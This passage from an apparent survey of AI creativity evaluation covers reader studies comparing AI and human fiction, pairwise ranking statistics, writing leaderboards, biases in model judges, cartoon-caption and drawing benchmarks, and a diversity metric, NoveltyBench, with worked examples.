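| Which is better written? | General readers | 57% | 70% |
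| Which is closer to the author's style? | Trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General readers | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for fine-tuned ChatGPT are the published estimates. Those for the prompted models follow from the published odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. Because a reader who picks one must reject the other, this is the square of the ordinary odds:

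odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Here p is the share of choices that went to the AI text. The writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for fine-tuned style therefore means that they chose the AI text 74% of the time (odds of 2.86 to 1). Their ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted text means that they chose the AI text 27% of the time (odds of 0.36 to 1). They thus preferred the human text a little under three times as often as the prompted AI text, although the paper describes "six- to eight-fold preferences". A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports somewhat larger margins, with experts choosing human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and AI writing in 62% afterward.

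The two groups thus disagreed about ordinary chatbot prose but agreed, to different degrees, about fine-tuned prose. Their reasons help explain this. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional impact, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Experts were also less likely to choose a prompted excerpt if Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, gave it a high score. General readers showed no such aversion. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning had removed many of the features that mark a text as a chatbot's. Clichés were one such feature, but the stylistic features the researchers measured accounted for only 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' preferences.

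The writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did on the quality of the prompted texts, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08, which is barely above chance. With 516 general readers, an average preference is still detectable, but one reader's vote is very weak evidence about a particular excerpt.

These results concern good prose more than creativity. Nobody asked the judges how original the excerpts were, and imitating an author favours a model trained on everything that author published.

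### Six stories and 1,682 readers

*Bot or not*, a study of general readers by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, attracted wide press coverage in August 2026, including Time's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, and the researchers sometimes gave the wrong author. Readers rated the ChatGPT stories higher, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026).

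People also gave a story higher ratings when they believed a person had written it. In two further experiments with 905 people, reported in the preprint of *Bot or not*, participants were no better than chance at telling the human and AI stories apart. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI did better, but those who said the same about fiction did not.

The result is less general than the number of readers suggests, because there were only three stories on each side. One weak human story could account for the difference in ratings, and fixing that would take more stories rather than more readers. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence's blind test has the same limitation. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that visitors to Lawrence's blog preferred the AI entries among eight stories of about 350 words. These readers had also chosen to take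 a quiz about AI writing, so they may not be typical.

The evidence is less clear on whether labelling a text as human or AI changes its ratings. In the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, Justin Berg reports that readers enjoyed identical text less if they thought AI was involved, and that nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced this penalty. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect. Its average ratings were 4.72 for stories labelled human and 4.52 for those labelled AI, but with about 250 readers across three groups, it could easily have missed a moderate penalty. Hiding the author from raters is an easy precaution whether or not labels have an effect.

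Ratings given after a few minutes' reading may also be poor predictors of what people buy. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI generation sold less than human-authored ones. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as marketing effort.

### Turning choices into scores

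Many benchmarks ask judges to choose between two answers because this is easier than giving each one a mark. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a score for every model. It assigns each model a strength θ, and estimates the strengths that best account for all the choices together. The chance that model i beats model j is:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two models' strengths. If A beats B 60% of the time, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A is 0.81 above C and should win 69% of their comparisons. The method can therefore rank models that were never compared directly. It assumes that one number can describe a model's strength, which is doubtful if one model writes better jokes and another better tragedies.

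*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) tested 16 models on three kinds of advertising task for 100 brands: an "insight" (a surprising observation of under ten words), an "idea" (a campaign concept of under 50 words) and a "wild idea" (an unconventional concept meant to make headlines). 678 people working in advertising, marketing and strategy compared pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They made 11,012 comparisons, about 16 each, and could skip a pair or mark its answers as too similar.

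DeepSeek Chat came first, with a strength of 0.18, and the lowest score was −0.27. With a gap of 0.45, the best model should beat the worst in 1 / (1 + e^−0.45) = 61% of comparisons. That is a small advantage, given that the models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already well out of date. Within a single type of prompt, the gap between best and worst rarely exceeded 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% win rate. The order also changed between groups. Australian and British participants tended to favour DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3.

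A 61% win rate could mean that the models' ideas are almost equally good, or that practitioners' tastes differ. If half of the practitioners always preferred one model and the other half always preferred another, each model would win 50% of the time even though every judge saw a clear difference. Having several people judge the same pair would separate the two explanations. The benchmark contains no ideas by people, so it cannot be used to compare the models with an advertising agency.

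All three researchers work for Springboards.ai, which makes AI software for the advertising industry. The finding that the choice of model hardly matters suits a company that sells tools built on models. This interest is unlikely to have affected the votes, which were blind and in random order, but it is a reason to read the practical advice with some care.

Bhat and colleagues repeated the comparisons with three set-ups of model judges. The judges' rankings correlated weakly and inconsistently with the practitioners', and each judge had its own biases. Bhat and colleagues conclude that model judges cannot replace people. They may well be right, but this is hard to test on their benchmark because the 16 models are so close together that even a second panel of practitioners might rank them in a noticeably different order. Knowing how well two such panels agree would make the model judges'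 correlations easier to interpret.

Practitioners' choices also don't show whether an advertisement works. Peruta (2026), in *AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones*, studied 3,000 American consumers and found that AI-made advertisements did worse than human-made ones even when people couldn't tell them apart.

### Three writing leaderboards

Several public leaderboards rank models on creative writing, and the best known rely on pairwise comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site converts these votes into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). The creative-writing ranking uses the votes on creative-writing prompts.

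Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A model that is d points ahead should win this share of comparisons:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On this scale, the whole range of the advertising benchmark would be 78 points.

Arena's visitors are closer to the general readers of the earlier experiments than to the trained writers. Surge AI objects that visitors often spend only a few seconds on a comparison and so reward confident, polished prose. In one model's story, a character sits in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there, a mistake that quick readers miss. Surge AI sells human evaluation and runs its own leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, with expert writers as judges, so it has a commercial reason to criticize Arena. But its objection fits the evidence that general readers rarely agree about individual texts.

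EQ-Bench Creative Writing uses a model as the judge instead of voters. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* describes the current version, in which each model answers 32 prompts three times. The judge scores the answers against a list of criteria and compares pairs of them to produce an Elo score. In May 2026, LLM Stats ranked Grok-4.1 Thinking first with 1721.9 and the ordinary Grok-4.1 second with 1708.6. On the usual Elo scale, a 13.3-point lead means winning 52% of comparisons. A Qwen3 model was third with 87.5%, which is evidently a mark out of 100 and not an Elo score, so the list doesn't show whether it is behind the Grok models.

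The third leaderboard, by Lech Mazur, originally gave stories absolute marks. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400–500 words, and each story had to include ten assigned elements, among them a character, an object, a setting and a motivation. Seven AI models judged every story by answering 16 questions about it, and a model's score was its average mark on a scale from 0 to 10. This version covered 50 models when it ended in August 2025.

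Mazur's newer version has model judges compare pairs of stories written to include the same ten elements. It turns these comparisons into ratings using Thurstone's model, which is like Bradley–Terry but assumes that perceived quality follows a normal distribution. Epoch AI points out that a model's rating depends on which other models are in the pool, so it can change even if the model's stories haven't. Epoch AI therefore kept the old scores for its own index of model capability, and labels the benchmark "flawed".

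In Mazur's April 2026 ranking of 23 models, GPT-5.4 took the first two places with different amounts of reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.7 came third. Claude refused 53 of 400 story prompts, and the ranking left out the missing stories. If the refused prompts were harder than average, its rating is slightly too high. Grok 4.1 Fast, a close relative of the models that led the EQ-Bench list, came 18th. The two rankings don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models, judges and prompts, but they show that a high place on one writing leaderboard doesn't guarantee a high place on another.

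### Four automatic measures

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested whether automatic measures could separate creative from uncreative texts. Three of the four look only at wording:

- The Creativity Index measures how much of a text consists of phrases that are not already on the web. For a given phrase length L, it takes the share of words that appear in new sequences of at least L words, then averages over several values of L.
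- Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and Jiang and colleagues used it in reverse to predict people's ratings of quality.
- Syntactic templates are common sequences of parts of speech, such as "determiner, noun, verb". A text that uses fewer of them has more varied sentences. A related measure is how far a program can compress the whole sequence of parts of speech, since repetitive sequences compress more.

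The fourth is a model judge, which grades the ideas against written criteria. Lu and colleagues compared texts from three fields. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the texts they had classed as creative and the second is for the others.

| Measure | Story plots (people / models) | Practical problems (unusual / ordinary solutions) | Research papers (accepted / rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
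| Creativity Index (higher = newer phrases) | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity (higher = less predictable) | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Texts with a common template (lower = more varied) | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |
| Compression ratio (lower = more varied) | 5.47 / 6.03 | 6.16 / 6.15 | 5.68 / 5.66 |
| Model judge (higher = better) | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

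On story plots, people score better than models on the Creativity Index by about three standard deviations, while models score better on perplexity by less than a tenth of one. Perplexity is therefore closer to uninformative here than to contradicting the index. The measures of sentence structure contradict each other more clearly. Accepted papers were less likely than rejected ones to contain a common template, yet their sentence patterns were very slightly more repetitive overall. Among solutions to the practical problems, the unusual ones used more templates than the ordinary ones, so an original idea can be expressed in ordinary sentences.

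The Creativity Index did well on plots, but it only had to separate human from machine writing. Lu and colleagues had labelled all 150 human plots creative and all 150 model plots uncreative, because earlier research had found the models' plots less varied and worse paced. Nobody had shown that each human plot was more creative than each machine one. When annotators compared 30 random pairs from each field, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time. Averaging the index over phrases of 5–7 words instead of 5–11 could also change the difference between two cases by a factor of two.

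The model judge was the only measure that clearly favoured the unusual solutions to practical problems, and it also favoured the human plots. But when Lu and colleagues had it assess the same text three times, its results were consistent only 40% of the time.

### Biases of model judges

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares a model judge with human readers on 15 long stories, five from each of three writing systems. The judge ranked the systems in the same order as the readers did, although its overall scores were 5.7 points higher on a 100-point scale. It was less reliable about individual stories. The correlation between its scores and the readers' was 0.55 overall and 0.38 for style and creativity, the lowest of the five qualities. The readers also differed from one another by an average of nine points on style and creativity, and 15 stories are too few for a precise correlation.

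Biases that favour some texts over others do more damage. Lu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the order of the answers influenced judges, and judges preferred text written by models. The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge chooses story A 80% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 1.39 and −0.20. If the bias adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever story comes first, it cancels in the average, 0.59, which means the judge would choose A 64% of the time without the bias. Mazur's leaderboard estimates its judges' preference for the first position and corrects for it. Bhat and colleagues randomized the order instead, which works well over thousands of votes but leaves each verdict biased.

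Length is easiest to control before the judging starts. Mazur's stories are about the same length, and the advertising ideas had a limit of 50 words. These controls keep added detail from raising scores, as it did for ChatGPT-4o on the Alternate Uses Task. They also restrict the test to short pieces, where a model has little chance to contradict its own plot. For longer work, researchers could compare stories of similar length or include length in the statistical analysis.

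Judges can also react to an author's name. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin asked 556 people and a panel of language models which of two texts better captured a particular style (Princeton CDH, 2025). They sometimes told the judges that a human had written an AI-generated text, or the reverse. The supposed author strongly biased both the people and the models. Benchmarks can remove this bias by leaving out the names.

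A preference for model-written style is harder to remove because it comes from the text itself. Using judges from several companies, as Mazur does, reduces the advantage a model gets from being judged by related models. But neither this nor a statistical correction for each judge's severity, like the one in AGC-Bench, removes a preference that all the judges share. Testing for a shared preference requires people's ratings of the same texts, and the experiment with trained writers and general readers suggests that the result would depend on who rated them.

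## Cartoon captions and drawings as tests for multimodal models

Most creativity tests for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, show the model a picture and ask for an answer in words. They measure how well the model understands an image or writes about it. PainterBench, a benchmark from 2026, tests whether models can make creative pictures.

### Matching, ranking and explaining captions

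Every week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in thousands of suggestions. Editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turns 14 years of these contests into three tasks. In one example, the cartoon shows oversized mugs and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?"

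- In the matching task, the model picks this caption from a list of five. The other four were finalists for other cartoons, so they are all good jokes but only one fits the picture.
- In the ranking task, the model chooses between the caption and a less successful entry for the same cartoon, such as "Welcome to Insomniacs Anonymous".
- In the explanation task, the model writes why the caption is funny. Crowd workers then compare its explanation with one by a member of the research team.

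These are some of the results, which include GPT-4 as it was in May 2023:

| | Matching | Ranking, crowd's favourites | Ranking, editors' finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| T5-11B, given only the captions | 19.4% | 59.4% | 64.5% |
| CLIP, given the cartoon | 62.3% | 57.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4, given a written description | 84.5% | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| Three people, given the cartoon | 94.0% | 83.7% | 64.6% |

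GPT-4 was given people's descriptions of the drawings, so it did not have to interpret them. In the last column, T5-11B, a text model that never saw the cartoons, predicted the editors' choices as well as the three people did. A caption's wording evidently helps predict its success, so a model can do part of the ranking task without understanding the joke. Matching does require the cartoon, since T5-11B scored no better than chance on that task.

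Crowd workers preferred human explanations of the cartoons' jokes to GPT-4's in 68% of comparisons. When all three workers judging a pair preferred the human explanation, GPT-4's usually described the scene incorrectly. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look at a man in a cave, and one of the two comments on not being a fan of modern architecture, but GPT-4's explanation identified the hole as the modern architecture.

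### Predicting which captions people prefer

The magazine also asks readers to rate the entries online as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released more than 250 million of these ratings, covering 2.2 million captions. The ratings give a full ranking for each contest, so researchers can control how hard it is to choose between two captions.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, paired captions from the top ten with captions ranked 1000–1009. A contest attracts over 6,000 entries, so even the weaker caption is in roughly the top sixth. GPT-4o picked the higher-ranked caption 67.3% of the time, even with explanations of both jokes from another model, o1-preview. A humour expert had judged that more than 85% of o1-preview's explanations captured the joke. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a lawyer, a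 literature student or the magazine's former cartoon editor, Bob Mankoff, raised its accuracy by at most three percentage points.

Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on 5,580 pairs from other contests, GPT-4o reached 82.4%. Five experts averaged 78%, and Mankoff, the best of them, scored 85%. On harder pairs, with one caption ranked 30–39 and the other 300–309, the fine-tuned model scored 63.2%, the experts averaged 61.6% and Mankoff scored 68%. The experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so the small differences between them and the model are uncertain. The gain from fine-tuning is large enough to be convincing, and it suggests that GPT-4o had understood most of the jokes but not known which ones this audience would like.

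Vural, Kukul and colleagues report more recent scores in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026). They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL with a method they call IRS, in which the model finds what is odd in a cartoon, looks for an interpretation that makes sense of it, and then chooses a caption.

| | Matching | Ranking, finalists | Top 10 or 1000–1009 | 30–39 or 300–309 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
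| One expert | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 21 other people | 53.0% | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 83.3% | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.0% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B with IRS | 69.3% | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |

o3 matches captions to cartoons much more accurately than Vural and colleagues' 21 participants, who scored 53%, but less accurately than Hessel and colleagues' three, who scored 94%. Two of those three were researchers who helped build the test. Current models may well do better, since o3 dates from April 2025.

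The expert's results are also odd, because the expert never missed a finalist but did worse than chance on the hardest pairs. Vural and colleagues think experts value originality and craft, while the crowd prefers accessible jokes. That is plausible, but the magazine publishes its finalists, so a person who has followed the contest for years may remember them. The round percentages also suggest that the expert answered few questions.

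On the hardest pairs, no score in the table is much better than guessing. *The New Yorker*'s readers may only slightly prefer one caption to the other in these pairs, in which case a low score is weak evidence about a model's sense of humour. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) makes the task difficult in a better way, by keeping the wide gap in quality but requiring the model to find one top-ten caption among several ranked 1000–1009.

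### Testing whether a model gets the joke

*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) introduces HumorBench, which avoids the question of taste by testing whether models can explain jokes. The benchmark has about 300 captioned cartoons, each with one to three facts that any correct explanation must mention. In one cartoon, a politician tells woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." The explanation must mention that people insult politicians by calling them weasels and that the word has a double meaning here. GPT-4o checks whether the model's explanations include each of the 499 facts.

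HumorBench's answer key suits its purpose because good explanations of a joke can differ but can all be expected to include the same central point. The model gets a written description instead of the cartoon, so the benchmark tests understanding of the joke and not of the image.

OpenAI's o3 came first with 87.5%, and several other models scored about 80%. On the 100 facts that models missed most often, o3 scored 59.9%. Some of these facts seem easy for people. In one cartoon, a shark with a swimmer standing on its back asks another shark for help carrying the groceries, and only 40% of models explained that the swimmer is the groceries. In another, an elf is upset by a message from Santa that goes "way beyond jolly", and no model explained that the elf has received a sexual advance from the boss.

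Narad and colleagues consider their scores an upper bound because GPT-4o wrongly passed 14.8% of bad explanations and wrongly failed only 6.5% of good ones. But good explanations were far more common, so these rates imply about eight wrong passes and 16 wrong fails among the 300 judgments they checked. The scores are therefore more likely to be slightly too low.

Models rank similarly on HumorBench and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. The correlation is 0.94 without OpenAI's o-series models, whose ARC-AGI scores came from specially tuned versions, and 0.65 with them. Two models whose reasoning training covered only technical subjects also did better on HumorBench than the versions without that training. Getting a joke therefore seems to depend heavily on general reasoning, as solving a lateral thinking puzzle does.

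### From picking captions to writing them

Zhang and colleagues found that language models judged captions better than crowd workers did but wrote worse ones than the top contestants. The standard for writing was much higher, because the top contestants had beaten thousands of other people. A comparison with typical entries would show whether models write worse captions than most people do.

Better judgment could still improve a model's writing. Zhou and colleagues suggest having a model write many captions and using their fine-tuned ranker to choose among them. Suppose a model writes 20 captions, one good enough to reach the top ten and 19 that would finish around 1000th. A ranker that gets 82.4% of such pairs right would place about three of the weaker captions above the best one (19 × 0.176 = 3.3), or seven if the gap in quality were as small as in the harder pairs. The ranker would remove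 many poor captions but often miss the best, and it can't help if the model never writes a good one.

People's ratings of generated captions directly measure how well models write them. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), 12 people rated captions for funniness from 1 to 5, with an automatic 1 for any caption unrelated to the cartoon. A method that gives a model several roles in turn averaged 3.51 and 3.38 on two sets of cartoons, while the best alternative averaged 3.11 and 2.47. These results compare ways of generating captions, so they don't show whether the models that judge captions best also write the best ones. Researchers could test this by having the same models rank and write captions, then comparing how the models place on each task.

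### Open-ended answers about images

MM-OPERA (2025) tests association between images with 11,497 open-ended items, whereas earlier tests usually offered a set of possible answers. In one of its two tasks, the model must explain what connects two apparently unrelated images, much as in the Remote Associates Test. In the other, it must apply the relationship shown by a pair of images to a new image. A model judge assesses both the answer and each step of the reasoning behind it. This can give credit for a sensible connection that the question writer did not think of, but the score then depends on the judge.

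Creation-MMBench (2025) covers more practical writing, with 765 cases across 51 types of image-based task. Each case has its own marking criteria. The judge assesses writing quality separately from consistency with the image, so a well-written story can still lose marks if it doesn't match the picture.

*What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests ten multimodal models with C2-Eval, which scores usefulness, originality and surprise. The models write stories based on images and answer image-based questions that have correct answers. A judge model scores the stories. For the questions, usefulness is the share of answers that are correct, and originality depends on how many different correct answers the tested model gives. Surprise is one minus the tested model's average confidence in its correct answers, so a model can get a higher creativity score by being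 less confident in them.

Which model ranks first depends on this definition. OpenAI's o4-mini led with an overall score of 59.5, ahead of Claude 3.7 with 56.6. On the questions, o4-mini scored 36.2 for surprise and Claude scored 12.6. If the question score used only usefulness and originality, Claude would lead 62.6 to 62.1.

All three benchmarks concern understanding images and writing about them. None of the tasks described here requires the model to produce an image.

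### Completing a drawing

*PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026) adapts a drawing test that psychologists have used for decades. The test-taker receives part of a shape and turns it into the most original drawing they can think of. Of PainterBench's 30 starting shapes, 20 are loose strokes and ten are outlines of objects such as scissors. The model draws on a small black-and-white canvas by calling tools for lines, circles, arcs and other figures. It sees the canvas after each turn and decides when to stop. It can undo or erase its own work but not the starting shape.

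Fourteen models completed every shape five times, producing 2,100 drawings. Crowd workers rated these and 300 drawings by people for creativity and for whether they showed a recognizable object or scene. The workers did not know that some of the drawings were made by machines. Individual raters agreed only weakly about creativity (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25), but each drawing had 12 ratings, and their average had a reliability of 0.80. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

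| Artist | Creativity | Recognizability | Ink compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.81 | 0.73 | +98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.71 | 0.70 | +137% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.68 | 0.44 | +85% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | +123% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.61 | 0.33 | +130% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +58% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.59 | 0.55 | +20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.37 | +268% |
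| Mistral Large 3 | 0.55 | 0.30 | +83% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.52 | 0.45 | +23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.42 | 0.39 | −19% |
| People | 0.41 | 0.53 | |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.40 | 0.32 | −2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.37 | 0.25 | +23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.35 | 0.33 | −45% |

On average, the models' drawings scored 0.56 for creativity and people's scored 0.41, but the models' drawings were harder to recognize (0.45 versus 0.53). GPT-6 Astra's average creativity score was higher than those of 299 of the 300 human drawings. In the earlier comparisons on word tasks, the best people usually matched or beat the models.

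The comparison with people is less exact than the comparison between models, because the human drawings came from an existing collection and started from different shapes than the models' drawings. The models also tended to draw more than people did, and drawings with more ink got higher creativity ratings (a correlation of 0.40). Ink doesn't fully explain the ratings, because Claude Opus 5 used by far the most and came eighth. It often finished the main figure early and then filled in the background. It once drew a nesting bird and then added rain for about 120 more turns, until the rain crowded the bird.

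The raters judged each drawing separately, so repeating an idea didn't lower a model's score. GPT-6 Astra drew a snail in 36 of its 150 drawings, and Mistral Large 3 drew a robot in 75.

### Separating the idea from the drawing

A good idea can look poor if the artist can't draw it. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender told the raters to judge the idea and ignore technical skill, but people can't easily judge the idea of a drawing they don't recognize. Ratings of creativity and recognizability correlated at 0.61 across the models' drawings.

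Naming an object to draw in the instructions raised the recognizability of GPT-5.6 Luna's drawings from 0.33 to 0.51, close to the human average. Asking for something a viewer could identify raised it from 0.35 to 0.52. So Luna could draw recognizable things but usually did not under the original instructions. That may not be a fault, since those instructions asked only for originality.

The drawing tools also affected creativity ratings. Luna's score rose from 0.61 to 0.68 when it could write SVG, a common code for describing graphics, and fell from 0.59 to 0.51 when it could draw only dots. Luna stayed above the human average throughout, and Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender conclude that the level of creativity does not depend on such choices. But switching to SVG would have moved Luna from fifth place to a tie for third, so the exact ranking may partly reflect how well each model handles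 the drawing tools.

Difficulty using the drawing software affects weak models' scores most. The software rejected 606 of Qwen3.5-9B's drawing operations, often because of coordinate errors. One of its canvases never changed, although the model titled it "Fish Shimmering with Geometric Movement". Its low score shows that it could not carry out the task, but is little evidence about its ideas.

### Models as judges of images

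Automatic scorers for drawings have much the same weakness as Ocsai has for alternate uses. AuDrA, which was trained on people's drawings, predicts human ratings of such drawings well (a correlation of 0.80). On PainterBench, however, its scores correlated strongly with the amount of ink (0.86), and it gave Claude Opus 5 the highest average. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender therefore trained their own scorer on the new ratings. It ranked models it had not seen in training almost exactly as the raters did (0.99), though its scores still correlated with ink at 0.70.

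In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) tested whether general-purpose models can judge the creativity of images without being trained for the task. Six models rated 992 images that DALL-E 3 generated from people's prompts and 1,500 sketches that people made from incomplete shapes. The table shows how closely the models' ratings correlated with human ratings.

| Judge | Generated images | Sketches |
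|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | 0.57 | 0.49 |

On the sketches, a much simpler measure does as well as these untrained judges. Edge density, the share of an image's pixels that lie on an edge, correlated with the human ratings at 0.64, higher than five of the six models. After Orwig and Beaty controlled for it, the models' correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.56. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings evidently reflected more than the amount of detail, while GPT-5.4 Mini's reflected little else. On the generated images, edge density was only weakly related to the human ratings (0.17), so those results are better evidence that the models can judge creativity.

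The models rated the generated images higher than people did, and the sketches lower. People gave the images an average of 2.39 out of 5 and the sketches 2.95, while the models' averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63 for the images and from 1.79 to 2.19 for the sketches. Orwig and Beaty link this to evidence that models favour work like their own. The simpler explanation is that they favour polish, since every generated image was polished and every human one was a rough sketch. Having the models rate polished images made by people would help separate the two explanations.

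Orwig and Beaty also had three of the models write out their reasoning before rating. This did not bring the ratings meaningfully closer to people's, and it lowered Qwen 3.6 Plus's correlation by about 0.07 on both sets. Other models sorted the 562,053 sentences of reasoning by topic. For the generated images, about a third of the sentences discussed originality and 12% discussed visual quality. For the sketches, the largest share (38%) described what was drawn. A model tended to rate an image higher than people had when it wrote more about quality, and lower when it wrote more about originality.

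It is less clear that the stated reasons caused the ratings. Another model, which saw only the reasoning with all digits removed, predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.82. Orwig and Beaty take this as evidence that the models didn't settle on a rating first and justify it afterwards. But a justification written afterwards would also fit the rating, so this result doesn't show which came first. A better test would be to change the reasoning and check whether the rating changes.

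The reasoning also shows what each model identified as the subject of a sketch. The models were at least partly right in 65% of cases where people agreed on the subject. Their ratings matched people's almost as well when the identification was wrong (a correlation of 0.43) as when it was right (0.49). The correlation was highest, at 0.55, for 82 sketches whose subject people could not agree on. The models therefore seem to respond largely to general features such as detail and composition. Ratings based on such features can correlate well with people's, but a model that relies on them might miss a clever idea in a simple drawing.

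Models can also be trained on experts' ratings. *CreBench* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2025) had three experts rate about 2,200 pieces of work by secondary-school students and AI systems on 12 qualities, giving 79,200 ratings. The work came from four design problems, such as getting cargo across a river, and included written ideas, records of the drawing process and finished drawings. A small model trained on these ratings scored 65.5% for agreement with the experts, compared with 29.3% for GPT-4V, a model from 2023. The trained model scored 84% on ideas but only 40% on finished drawings.

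## Sampling the same prompt many times to measure variety

To measure a model's output diversity, or how much its answers differ from one another, researchers give it the same prompt many times in separate conversations. For example, almost a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's PainterBench drawings were of snails, which nobody could tell from a single drawing.

Few benchmarks sample the same prompt many times. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, reviewed 67 benchmark papers and found that more than 90% evaluated models on a single answer per prompt. One practitioner in *Beyond One Output* (2026) complained that a single output from one model could equally have come from another. Another practitioner had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to look for rare behaviour.

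The number of samples limits what such a test can find. If a model offers an idea in 5% of its responses, the idea has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 10 samples (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 92% chance in 50.

### Ten answers in three groups

Counting different answers requires a rule for when two answers differ. "Under a flowerpot" and "beneath a potted plant" share only the word "a", but they describe the same hiding place for a key. Zhang and colleagues treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model on 1,000 of them. Their program takes the tested model's answers in order and compares each with a random member of every existing group. An answer that matches none of them starts a new group. The first NoveltyBench score is the number of groups among ten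 answers.

The second score, utility, also depends on quality and on the user's patience. It assumes that after each answer the user has a probability p of asking for another, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.8, so later answers count for less. A repeated idea earns nothing. An answer that starts a new group earns a quality mark u from 1 to 10, based on a reward model's score. For k answers:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ uᵢ

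The sum covers only the answers that start a new group, and i is the answer's position. Suppose a model is asked ten times where to hide a spare key, and its answers fall into three groups:

| Group | Positions | Quality | Weight of first appearance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a flowerpot | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 0.8⁰ = 1 | 6.00 |
| With a neighbour | 3, 9 | 8 | 0.8² = 0.64 | 5.12 |
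| In a tin behind the shed | 7 | 9 | 0.8⁶ = 0.26 | 2.36 |

The points add up to 13.48. Multiplying by 0.2 / (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 0.224, gives a utility of 3.02 out of 10. If the three ideas had come in the first three answers, the utility would have been 4.07. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.24.

The 2025 paper tested 20 models, all of which are now old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 groups and a utility of 2.36, barely more than a model would score by repeating one perfect answer. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 groups and a utility of 3.27. Some of the smallest models gave the most varied answers. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 groups, but low quality marks kept its utility at 2.81. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility, 4.63, with 5.66 groups.

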